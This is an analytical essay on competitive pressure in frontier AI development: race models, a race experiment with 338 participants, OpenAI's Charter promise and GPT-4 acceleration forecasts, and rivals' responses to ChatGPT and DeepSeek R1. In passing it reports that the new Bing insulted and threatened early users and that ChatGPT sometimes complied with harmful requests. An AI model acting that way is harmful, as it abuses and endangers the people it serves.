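Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much each cause contributes to the pressure to race. In the model, three companies choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger for a company to accept the delay. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole race.

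| Why the company hurries | Formula | Reduction needed, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting: it prefers its rewards sooner | *r* | 0.25% |
| Shared hazard: it bears only part of the danger it adds | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50% |
| Contest: arriving earlier improves its chance of the prize | κ(*N* − 1)π | 7.5% |
| Total | | about 8.3% |

*N* is the number of companies, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. π is the share of the industry's total stakes that comes from the prize for commercial leadership, here half. κ, here 0.075, measures how much a head start helps. At this value, a one-year lead makes a company's odds against a rival 2.5 times as good. A rule that binds every company would leave only the first row, because it removes the chance to get ahead and makes the companies take all of the danger into account.

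Gan estimated the 7.5% indirectly, by assuming that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research and attributing to the contest whatever the other two causes could not explain. The danger is also an assumption, taken from a scenario in which a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. On these assumptions, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

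The contest's share of that difference depends on which cause Gan removes first. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls to 12%, so the contest seems to account for 91% of the difference. If Gan removes the shared-hazard problem first, the risk falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only 39%. The two causes multiply each other's effects, so there is no single correct split. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%, but it drops to 44% if the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%. Anyone who tries to divide responsibility by causal contribution has the same problem.

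In Gan's model, restraint by one company lowers the risk somewhat. If one of the three companies adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they devote to research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Adding competitors raises the risk, which is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three and 81% with four.

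Gan also finds that the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if each immediately published all its capability research, since nobody could get ahead. Real open-source releases are late and incomplete, and they help foreign rivals, whom the model omits.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model each company gains as much from hurrying as before. Its audits could still reduce risk by getting companies to devote more computing power to safety. If every company raised that share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the companies would also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, which would undo some of the benefit. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would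 be about 4%. In the model, a government that promotes safety work but lets companies set their own pace therefore leaves most of the risk in place.

### An experiment with 338 people

All these results assume that companies calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a technology company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Players could see each other's previous moves and positions.

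| Your choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | You earn 1 | You earn 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | You earn 2.4 | You earn 2 |

After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a player who won or tied risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

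Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but the average share of Unsafe choices after the first round was 56% in both groups. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict how they played, but it did not. They later added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, and its Unsafe share was higher, at 64%.

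The prize may help explain why the 60% and 90% groups behaved alike. In a nine-round game, the average length under the rules, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and has expected earnings of 103 if the maximum risk is 60%, or 99 if it is 90%. The risk of a setback is then about 7% or 10%, respectively. That difference hardly matters when half a step decides who gets 100 units, so a different prize might have produced a different result.

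The findings about competition come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, which Fernández Domingos and Han designed after seeing that their main predictions had failed. The clearest pattern is that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Among players whose own last move was Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last move was Unsafe as they were if it was Safe (coefficient 0.607).

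The evidence on race position is weaker. When both players had last chosen Safe, each extra step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296), which was only just significant at the usual 0.05 level (*p* = 0.048). That significance depended on controlling for each player's first move. Without that control, the coefficient was −0.238 and not significant (*p* = 0.113). Among players whose own last move was Unsafe, being further ahead instead went with slightly more Unsafe play. The paper's title therefore overstates its results. In the statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, neither a rival's last move nor race position quite reached significance.

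A player's position in the race is also hard to separate from their character, because a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival. For the same reason, winners were on average less safe than losers. The rules guarantee this difference, so it is not evidence of how winning affects people. But the player in front had usually taken more risks to get there, even if they were now being more careful.

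### The leader's danger and the follower's temptation

In the experiment, the pressure to take risks falls mainly on the player behind, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* all the danger comes from the company in front. The two results are compatible, because the player under the most pressure need not be the one creating the danger. A leader creates the hazard by moving beyond what safety research can handle, which also leaves its follower further behind and may tempt the follower to cut corners. If the follower then overtakes, the hazard depends on the follower's capability instead.

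This makes the leader responsible for more than the risk it takes itself, but it doesn't excuse the follower. Pressure can explain why someone took a risk without justifying it. The experiment's players could also harm only themselves, because a setback cost only the winner money. Nobody had to decide whether to expose a rival or the public to a disaster to catch up. People might be more careful in that position, or less careful if others would suffer most of the harm.

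*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also does not cover that decision. In the paper, the follower has no precautions to skip, and its systems are harmless as long as a more capable one exists. A real follower can release a weaker model without proper testing, and somebody can use it in a cyberattack while the leader is still well ahead.

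## What OpenAI wrote about races between 2018 and 2023

Pressure from rivals is a weaker excuse for a developer that foresaw the race. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and became the leader in release, its staff had been writing about the danger of AI races for more than four years. They discussed the danger in a statement of principles in 2018, a research paper in 2019 and a report on GPT-4 in March 2023.

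### The promise in the 2018 Charter

OpenAI first published its Charter in April 2018, according to a blog post by the programmer Willison (2026). The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and assist it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

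This kind of promise is valuable in the 2013 race model because a follower that drops out lets the leader take more care. OpenAI's help might also widen the leader's lead over any third team. But the promise applies only when OpenAI is behind, so it doesn't limit OpenAI's speed when it is ahead.

The trigger is hard to apply. OpenAI would have to judge whether a competitor was careful and well-intentioned, knowing that a favourable answer would take OpenAI out of the race. It would also have to estimate the competitor's chance of success without seeing all of its unreleased work. Suppose OpenAI put a rival's chance of building AGI within two years at 60% and its own at 55%. The rival would pass the two-year test, but it might not build AGI first. Near ties like this are the most dangerous races in the 2013 model, so the promise is hardest to apply when it is most needed.

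The vague wording also makes the promise less believable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public commitments as a way of "tying hands", because a company that breaks one faces consequences, such as a damaged reputation. OpenAI could avoid most of those consequences by saying that the conditions had not been met, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

OpenAI might face legal trouble even if it were willing to stop competing, because antitrust law exists partly to prevent rivals from agreeing not to compete. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists output restrictions and market division among the antitrust problems that AI companies might face if they cooperated on safety. Fear of an investigation could deter them even from legal cooperation. The companies can't remove that obstacle themselves, but Felstead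 suggests that the US government could pass legislation or issue guidance to protect this kind of cooperation.

In another of the Charter's principles, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affected society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. The two principles are compatible, since a company can try to lead and still step aside if it fails. But as long as a company stays at the cutting edge, it adds to the pressure on everyone else.

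### What the 2019 paper asked of companies and governments

The Charter named the danger but did not explain how it would arise. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, explained this a year later in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They argued that customers, courts and regulators, who together keep drug companies careful, may put too little pressure on AI companies.

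Customers can't easily tell how safe an AI system is, and even its developer may misjudge it. Waiting to see which systems fail doesn't help much if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. The harm may also fall on people who never bought the product. If a court buys a biased tool for predicting who will reoffend, the tool harms the defendants. A company also can't pay more in damages than it has, so one worth $10 billion loses no more in a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion than in one that costs $10 billion. And if AI advances in sudden jumps, the legal response may come too late.

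Competition weakens these incentives further. Askell and colleagues identified five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate by taking care. One is trust, or how likely each company thinks it is that the other will be careful. The others are the payoffs in the four possible outcomes. If *p* is the probability that the rival is careful, a company does better by taking care when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

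Here *a* is a company's payoff if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is hasty and *d* if both are hasty. In the stag hunt described earlier, these payoffs were 3, 0, 2 and 1, and a company needed *p* to be above 1/2. The table changes one payoff at a time. The numbers are invented, but the factors and the ways to bring them about come from the paper.

| Factor | Change in payoff | Trust now needed | What could bring it about |
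|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | *a* rises from 3 to 4 | 1/3 | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | *b* rises from 0 to 0.5 | 1/3 | Companies share solutions to safety problems |
| Low advantage | *c* falls from 2 to 1 | 1/3 | Regulators fine companies that neglect safety |
| Shared downside | *d* falls from 1 to 0.5 | 1/3 | Courts make companies pay for harm |

Trust can build on itself, because a company that visibly trusts its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back, and distrust can build in the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore wanted companies to correct false beliefs about how far their interests conflicted, and to avoid needlessly hostile talk about AI development. They also proposed joint safety research and more openness to outsiders, for instance by explaining release decisions or paying people to find flaws. Finally, they proposed penalising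 careless companies and rewarding careful ones, perhaps with praise, money or early access to the newest computing hardware.

Askell and colleagues left most of the work of organising cooperation to companies, arguing that companies would share the gains and so had a reason to do it. They expected governments to oversee systems on which people's safety depended, and discussed fines and liability. But they left the "proper role" of governments in solving the problem to future research.

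The 2019 paper's best example of self-regulation suggests that companies also need a regulator. It compares an industry body that inspects American nuclear power plants with a voluntary programme in the chemical industry, and notes that researchers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. This may be because a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties. The paper gave companies a list of things to try, but offered governments little advice beyond a warning that the market might not provide enough safety.

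### The forecasts for GPT-4

By 2023 OpenAI was studying how launching GPT-4 would affect the race. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published on launch day, used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner.

To estimate this risk, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the launch, such as a different date, publicity strategy or way of selling the product, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The forecasters expected several changes to reduce acceleration, including waiting another six months and launching more quietly than OpenAI had launched GPT-3 in 2020.

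OpenAI did not publish the size of these effects, the number of forecasters or the indicators they used. Without knowing the size, it is hard to judge the decision that followed. OpenAI had a good case for going ahead if a six-month delay would have slowed the rest of the industry by a week, but a much weaker one if it would have slowed the industry by five months. OpenAI called its forecasting method experimental.

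In a separate evaluation, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was most likely to affect international stability by increasing demand for competing products in other countries. OpenAI also listed conditions that could speed up the race, including government innovation policies and existing export-control agreements. It therefore saw governments as part of the cause, as well as a possible source of rules.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 without waiting the extra six months. It had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because of acceleration risk. It described the launch as a balance between limiting risk, making good uses possible and learning from how people used the model. It also said it had learned from recent launches that limiting publicity may not help much when a product gives people easy access to new abilities. It probably meant ChatGPT, which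 it had introduced four months earlier as a "research preview".

### Does OpenAI still stand by its promise?

OpenAI was still citing the Charter promise when it launched GPT-4. In February 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it as one of the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* quotes it in a footnote to the discussion of acceleration.

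The promise also survived OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that its new for-profit company would publish the Charter. In its *November update*, Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, listed the promise to stop and assist among the commitments that remained.

The status of the promise became less clear in April 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published five new principles that did not include it (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*). In the closest passage, he writes that OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could mean several developers pausing at once, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to giving up its own attempt so that a rival can finish safely.

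Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman did not go that far. *Our principles* does not withdraw the promise, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. But that month OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that the five new principles guided its work. Altman had promised to be open about when, how and why those principles changed, but he gave no reason for leaving out the promise to step aside.

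In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards for AI developers. They also said that competition drives progress and protects against concentrated power. OpenAI has not formally withdrawn its promise to stop competing, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

By then Anthropic was narrowly ahead, so OpenAI was in the follower's position that its Charter promise was written for. OpenAI could argue that a lead of about two months is too small to show who will build AGI first, and that Google would keep racing if OpenAI stopped. The Charter's wording does not settle whether either argument is good enough.

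### From foresight to blame

Askell and colleagues had allowed that a company might cut corners without foreseeing the consequences. OpenAI could not use that excuse for GPT-4, because its staff had explained how a race could lower safety standards and its forecasters had considered this particular launch. The forecasters expected a later launch to reduce acceleration, which also weakens the defence that rivals would have moved just as fast anyway.

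The evidence about ChatGPT is weaker. The Charter was about the last stage of AGI development. Three employees wrote the 2019 paper about companies in general, and they called it an open question whether a harmful race would happen. Neither document predicted how one popular chatbot would affect competition, and the GPT-4 forecasts came out after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's comment about quiet launches suggests that the company learned part of the lesson from ChatGPT.

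A company can foresee a harm and still be right to go ahead. OpenAI could argue that another delay would have kept a useful product from people or let a less careful company take the lead. But that depends on how much the delay would have slowed the race, and OpenAI published only the direction of the effect, not its size. Because it had commissioned the forecasts, it was better placed than its critics to show that the benefits of launching were worth the extra pressure.

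If a developer gets more blame because it studied the race, its rivals will learn not to study it. It is fairer to judge each developer by what it could easily have found out. By that standard, a rival that launched a major model without asking how it would affect the race deserves no less blame than OpenAI, especially since anyone could read the 2019 paper.

Publishing the analysis also helped people outside OpenAI. Felstead's case for changing antitrust policy draws on both the Charter and the 2019 paper. Governments had access to the same warnings, so from 2019 it was harder for them to claim they had not been told the market might fail. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these warnings, which made other developers and governments more answerable for ignoring the problem. It deserves less credit for the GPT-4 forecasts, because it published them on launch day, too late for outsiders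 to use them to argue for a delay.

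## ChatGPT's release and how rivals responded

OpenAI had written about races in general terms for years before its release of ChatGPT set off a rush. Within four months, Google announced a chatbot it had been in no hurry to release, Microsoft rebuilt its search engine around OpenAI's technology, and Anthropic released a model it had been holding back. OpenAI moved first, but that doesn't settle who was leading the race or who is most to blame for the rush.

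### From November 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT while holding back a more capable model, GPT-4. It built ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022, and offered it free as a "research preview" to collect feedback (OpenAI, 2022). The announcement listed the chatbot's faults, such as wrong answers that sounded plausible and occasional compliance with harmful requests. Altman had already shown GPT-4 to Microsoft's leaders in August 2022, at a dinner at Bill Gates's house. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes an account of the dinner from a draft book by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

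| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| Early December | Google's leaders tell staff that they won't rush out a chatbot |
| By 22 December | Reports appear of a "code red" at Google |
| Late January 2023 | Microsoft invests another $10 billion in OpenAI |
| 1 February | OpenAI starts selling a paid version of ChatGPT |
| 6 February | Google announces its chatbot, Bard |
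| 7 February | Microsoft announces a new version of its search engine, Bing |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases Claude |
| 21 March | Google starts letting the public use Bard |

About a week after ChatGPT came out, Google's leaders were still defending their caution. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* (2022) describes a meeting at which employees asked whether the company was losing its edge to less careful start-ups. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, replied that Google had more to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up did.

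Two weeks later, Google was treating ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search business, according to a New York Times report relayed by SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). Pichai moved teams onto new AI products ahead of a conference expected in May, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* reported that he also brought in Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for several meetings. The Decoder later cited a Bloomberg report that every major Google service with more than a billion users had to include generative AI within months.

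Pichai (2023) announced Bard on 6 February in *An important next step on our AI journey*. Google first released it to "trusted testers" and ran it on a small version of its language model LaMDA. Microsoft announced the new Bing the next day. Nadella told an interviewer that Google was the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Bove (2023) reports in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* that Bard made a factual error in a promotional video that same week, and that Google's market value fell by more than $100 billion. In early March, Google employees questioned Pichai about the company's plans after a demonstration of Bard that Mollman (2023) describes as "demoralizing".

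### The chatbots that Google and Anthropic held back

Google had introduced LaMDA in 2021, and from August 2022 it let members of the public try the model, but only in a few structured demonstrations. Dean told staff in December that chatbots could be biased, abusive or wrong, and that this mattered especially in search. Pichai and Dean also feared that a faulty chatbot would damage people's trust in Google's other products. Much of Google's caution therefore came from concern for its reputation. Such caution still protects the public, but it may end if the company's commercial interests change.

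Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. In March 2023 it said it had started to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated this account in 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

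Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, praised Anthropic's decision to delay releasing Claude in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which she wrote with two colleagues for CSET. The paper is about costly signals, which are more believable than promises that can be broken without loss. Anthropic's delay carried what the paper calls instalment costs, which fall due over time, in this case the revenue it might have earned by releasing Claude early. Toner and her colleagues wrote that the delay showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused. They were less impressed by OpenAI's signals. OpenAI had published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks, but ChatGPT's launch four months earlier had overshadowed it.

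Altman reportedly complained that the paper criticised OpenAI's safety work while praising Anthropic's, and that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. That may be a fair complaint about Toner's position on the board, but it doesn't show that the paper's comparison of the two companies was wrong. The dispute contributed to Altman's brief removal as chief executive in November 2023. Another board member, Tasha McCauley, testified that he was removed partly because he had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should leave the board.

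The paper's argument has weak points. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue it gave up, or whether such a small company could have served millions of users. Toner and her co-authors admit that few people noticed the signal, because Anthropic explained the delay in the middle of a long document. Restraint can solve a coordination problem only if rivals see it. Some observers also suspect that OpenAI had heard about Claude and hurried to release a chatbot first. If so, Claude added to the pressure on OpenAI even before Anthropic released it.

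### Was OpenAI the leader?

Before ChatGPT, Google was a more obvious candidate for leader than OpenAI, as Goldman (2025) points out in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern large language models, and its DeepMind laboratory had built a program that beat the world champion at Go. In 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, forwarded the email to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI, according to GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. In search, Google had about 93% of the market in February 2023, while Microsoft's Bing had just over 3%.

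The launch therefore fits two descriptions. If Google was the leader, OpenAI was a follower that overtook it by taking less care, as the follower does in the 2013 model when the leader commits to full safety. If OpenAI was the leader, it set a pace that a much richer company then felt it had to match.

Google cannot claim to be a leader and also use a follower's best excuse, which is that it must avoid falling further behind. It had no product to match ChatGPT, but it had more money and more users than OpenAI, and its research was at least comparable.

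The roles reversed three years later, when Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. By the start of December, Altman had declared a "code red" of his own. OpenAI postponed other projects, including advertising, to work on ChatGPT, and Altman promised staff that a new model would come out the following week.

### What changed and what people said about it later

Google moved staff to new projects, announced Bard only two months after telling employees that it would not rush, and merged its two AI research units in 2023 under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Fortune (2026) attributes the merger to competition from products such as ChatGPT and the need to pool computing power. All of this made Google faster, but there is less evidence that it also became less careful. The clearest example, mentioned in *Decoding Intentions*, is a "green lane" that Google created to speed up safety and ethics reviews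 of its products. A quicker review can still be thorough, but Google wanted one because of competition with OpenAI.

The executives' later accounts need more caution, because each had a reason to tell the story flatteringly. In 2025 Pichai credited OpenAI with releasing first and said Google's chatbot had still had "a lot of issues" in 2022, NDTV reported. This agrees with what he and Dean told staff at the time, so it is probably true. He also recalled being "excited" by ChatGPT because "the window had shifted", according to The Hans India's *Sundar Pichai Admits Google Was Ready for ChatGPT but Moved Too Cautiously*. Reports from December 2022 suggest alarm at least as much as excitement.

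Pichai thought that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "a few months down the line". Google opened Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If Pichai was counting from ChatGPT's release, ChatGPT hardly changed the launch date and mainly affected how much of Google worked on AI. If he was counting from Bard's release, ChatGPT brought the launch forward by a few months.

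Hassabis told the video journalist Cleo Abram in April 2026 that all the major laboratories had similar systems in 2022. If so, OpenAI's contribution to the race was smaller, since another company could soon have released its own system. But Hassabis also said he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and do more scientific work. This suggests that a company with a similar system might not have released it. His preference did not decide what Google did, however. The company created a unit to compete, and he took charge of it.

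Altman gave his account in an email to Musk in February 2023, when there had been less time for hindsight. He wrote that OpenAI had prevented Google or anyone else from being on a path to "unilateral control over AGI". This explains why OpenAI wanted to compete with Google, but not why it had to release a chatbot in November 2022. The email is also an example of enmity in the 2013 model's sense, because Altman saw a rival's victory as a danger in itself.

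### Who is to blame for the hurry?

The case against OpenAI is that releasing ChatGPT removed its rivals' reasons for waiting. Google had worried that people would not forgive a chatbot's mistakes. ChatGPT made plenty of mistakes and still reached 100 million users within two months, so Google had much less reason to worry. Google also now risked losing users if it waited, because people who wanted a chatbot could go elsewhere. Anthropic's restraint depended even more directly on other companies, because it was holding back its own model only until somebody else released a comparable one, as OpenAI then did.

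OpenAI can reply that it didn't force anyone to follow. Developers were already using GPT-3.5 models, and ChatGPT mainly made one free and easy to talk to. Google could have kept testing LaMDA while it watched what went wrong with ChatGPT. In December Dean warned that other companies' chatbots would "make stuff up", and two months later Google's chatbot got a fact wrong in an advertisement.

The threat to Google's search business also proved smaller than the company had feared. In October 2023 Fortune (2023) called Bing "still a bit player", and Nadella later said he had challenged Google out of "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). Google could not have known this in December 2022, and its response may be one reason Bing gained so little. Google reacted much as people did in the online experiment, where players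 tended to copy a rival's risks. But Google had months to decide, and its choices affected people outside the race.

Microsoft has a weaker claim to have been defending itself. It had little search market share to lose, and Nadella openly wanted Google to react, though wanting Google to compete is different from wanting it to skip its tests. But Microsoft had good reason to expect trouble from a hasty launch, because its chatbot Tay had produced racist messages within 24 hours of its release in 2016. In February 2023 the new Bing insulted and threatened some of its first users, and Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations.

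No rule required any of these companies to wait. American law did not make developers test a chatbot before releasing it, and the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. In January 2023, "legal issues" delayed OpenAI's plan to charge for ChatGPT, which was already public. At the end of March, four months after the launch, Italy's data-protection authority forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there under existing law. About a year after the launch, Lawfare described Washington as "still reeling".

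The lack of testing rules explains how rivals responded to ChatGPT better than it explains the launch. A testing rule might not have stopped the launch, since GPT-3.5 models were already in use and people knew many of their faults. It might have made more difference to the companies that responded. Google would have had to keep its reviews above a legal minimum, however worried it was about search, and would have known that Microsoft had to do the same.

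### Did OpenAI expect the reaction?

OpenAI does not seem to have expected ChatGPT to be so popular. Willison (2023) quotes a report that some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch.

Toner, a former director, testified that OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Altman countered that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. The low-key launch supports OpenAI's claim that it was planning something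 small. It also meant that the directors, who were best placed to ask how rivals would react, couldn't do so beforehand.

Altman had been thinking about rivals, however. On 1 October 2022 he emailed the board about a plan to release a language model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before Stability AI, a start-up known for its open models, or anyone else did. In the email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), he argued that the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money.

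Two months before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive expected that releasing a different product would hold competitors back. That argument makes some sense for start-ups that need investors, but much less for Google, which could pay for its own response. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI executive, wrote in a text message that year that rushing out a model "at any cost" because of Stability was not in line with her motivations.

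OpenAI knew by January that ChatGPT was popular, though its popularity may have surprised the company in November. In mid-January, Nadella asked when OpenAI would begin charging and told Altman that "sooner is best". Altman said the only real reason to rush was that OpenAI was running out of capacity. Two weeks later he reported six million daily users and 50 million people turned away. By the time OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March, it also had its forecasters' predictions about acceleration.

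### The five questions for four companies

OpenAI did the most to intensify the race in these months, because ChatGPT's launch changed what every rival thought the public would accept. Microsoft added pressure by pushing OpenAI to earn money from its technology and then using that technology to challenge Google. Google's response expanded the race, since it could put AI in front of billions of existing users. Anthropic contributed the least, because ChatGPT had already been public for fifteen weeks when Claude came out.

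The companies differed less in what they knew. Google and Anthropic had already given reasons for holding their chatbots back, and Microsoft had seen its Tay chatbot fail. OpenAI underestimated how popular ChatGPT would be, but it had been warning about races since before it started selling chatbots.

OpenAI had more to lose by holding back than Google or Microsoft did. Murati testified that Altman had said OpenAI needed to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft's investments coming, and the next investment was worth up to $10 billion. A long delay might have put that money at risk, though the documents don't show that Microsoft would have stopped investing over one chatbot. Google could have waited a few months, even with impatient investors. Microsoft would have given up a chance to grow in search, but it grew little there anyway. Anthropic did wait, and by late 2026 it was narrowly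 ahead of the others. It couldn't have known in 2022 that it would catch up, but its example weakens the excuse that no company could hold back.

Microsoft stood to gain the most money. In early 2023 it was aiming for a $92 billion return on about $13 billion invested in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). OpenAI got $10 billion from Microsoft and a product it could sell for $20 a month. Google lost market value at first, but its Gemini chatbot had 650 million monthly users by October 2025. Anthropic also benefited, though less. Google announced a cloud-computing partnership with Anthropic the week before it announced Bard, so it was helping a competitor grow while trying to catch up with OpenAI.

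None of the four could make binding rules for the whole industry, although Google and Microsoft had enough influence to press governments for them. Microsoft and OpenAI could set rules for their own partnership, and they had a joint safety board to review releases. But McCauley testified that a test version of GPT-4 was released in India without the joint board's review, and that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors.

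## DeepSeek's R1 and followers that close the gap

It is hard to say whether OpenAI was leading the race or overtaking Google when it released ChatGPT, but DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, was clearly a follower when it released R1 on 20 January 2025. Within two weeks, OpenAI had promised to bring some releases forward and to show users more of how its models reasoned.

### What DeepSeek released

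R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 worked in a similar way, but OpenAI hid most of the steps. DeepSeek showed them and also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, under a licence that lets anyone copy, change or sell them.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares R1 with OpenAI's o1, using o1 scores from OpenAI's own reports because o1 was hard to use from mainland China.

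| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and most programming but was weaker on factual knowledge. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag by how much earlier a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. By that measure, R1 was 130 days behind.

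The cost of training caused more argument. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, the model it built R1 from, at $5.6 million. DatacenterDynamics called that figure imprecise, because it covered a single training run and was calculated as if DeepSeek had rented the chips. Guo and colleagues put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at another $294,000, calculated the same way. Neither figure includes the cost of buying the hardware. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions" to train, according to Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*. Amodei was defending his own company, but if he was right, DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper than a comparable American one, rather than hundreds of times.

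Investors reacted strongly to R1 because it seemed to undermine the assumption that better AI would always need more computing power, as The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* explained. On 27 January, the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, which VentureBeat called the largest one-day loss for any US company. The size of the lag can't account for the alarm, because Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 caused no such panic when it came out in 2024, though it was only 71 days behind by Raschka's measure.

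### How American companies and officials responded

Altman responded that night. He called R1 impressive for its price and added, "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. This was an escalation, because a leader was speeding up in response to a follower. But he didn't say which releases he meant or whether OpenAI would test them less, so the post isn't evidence that OpenAI became less careful.

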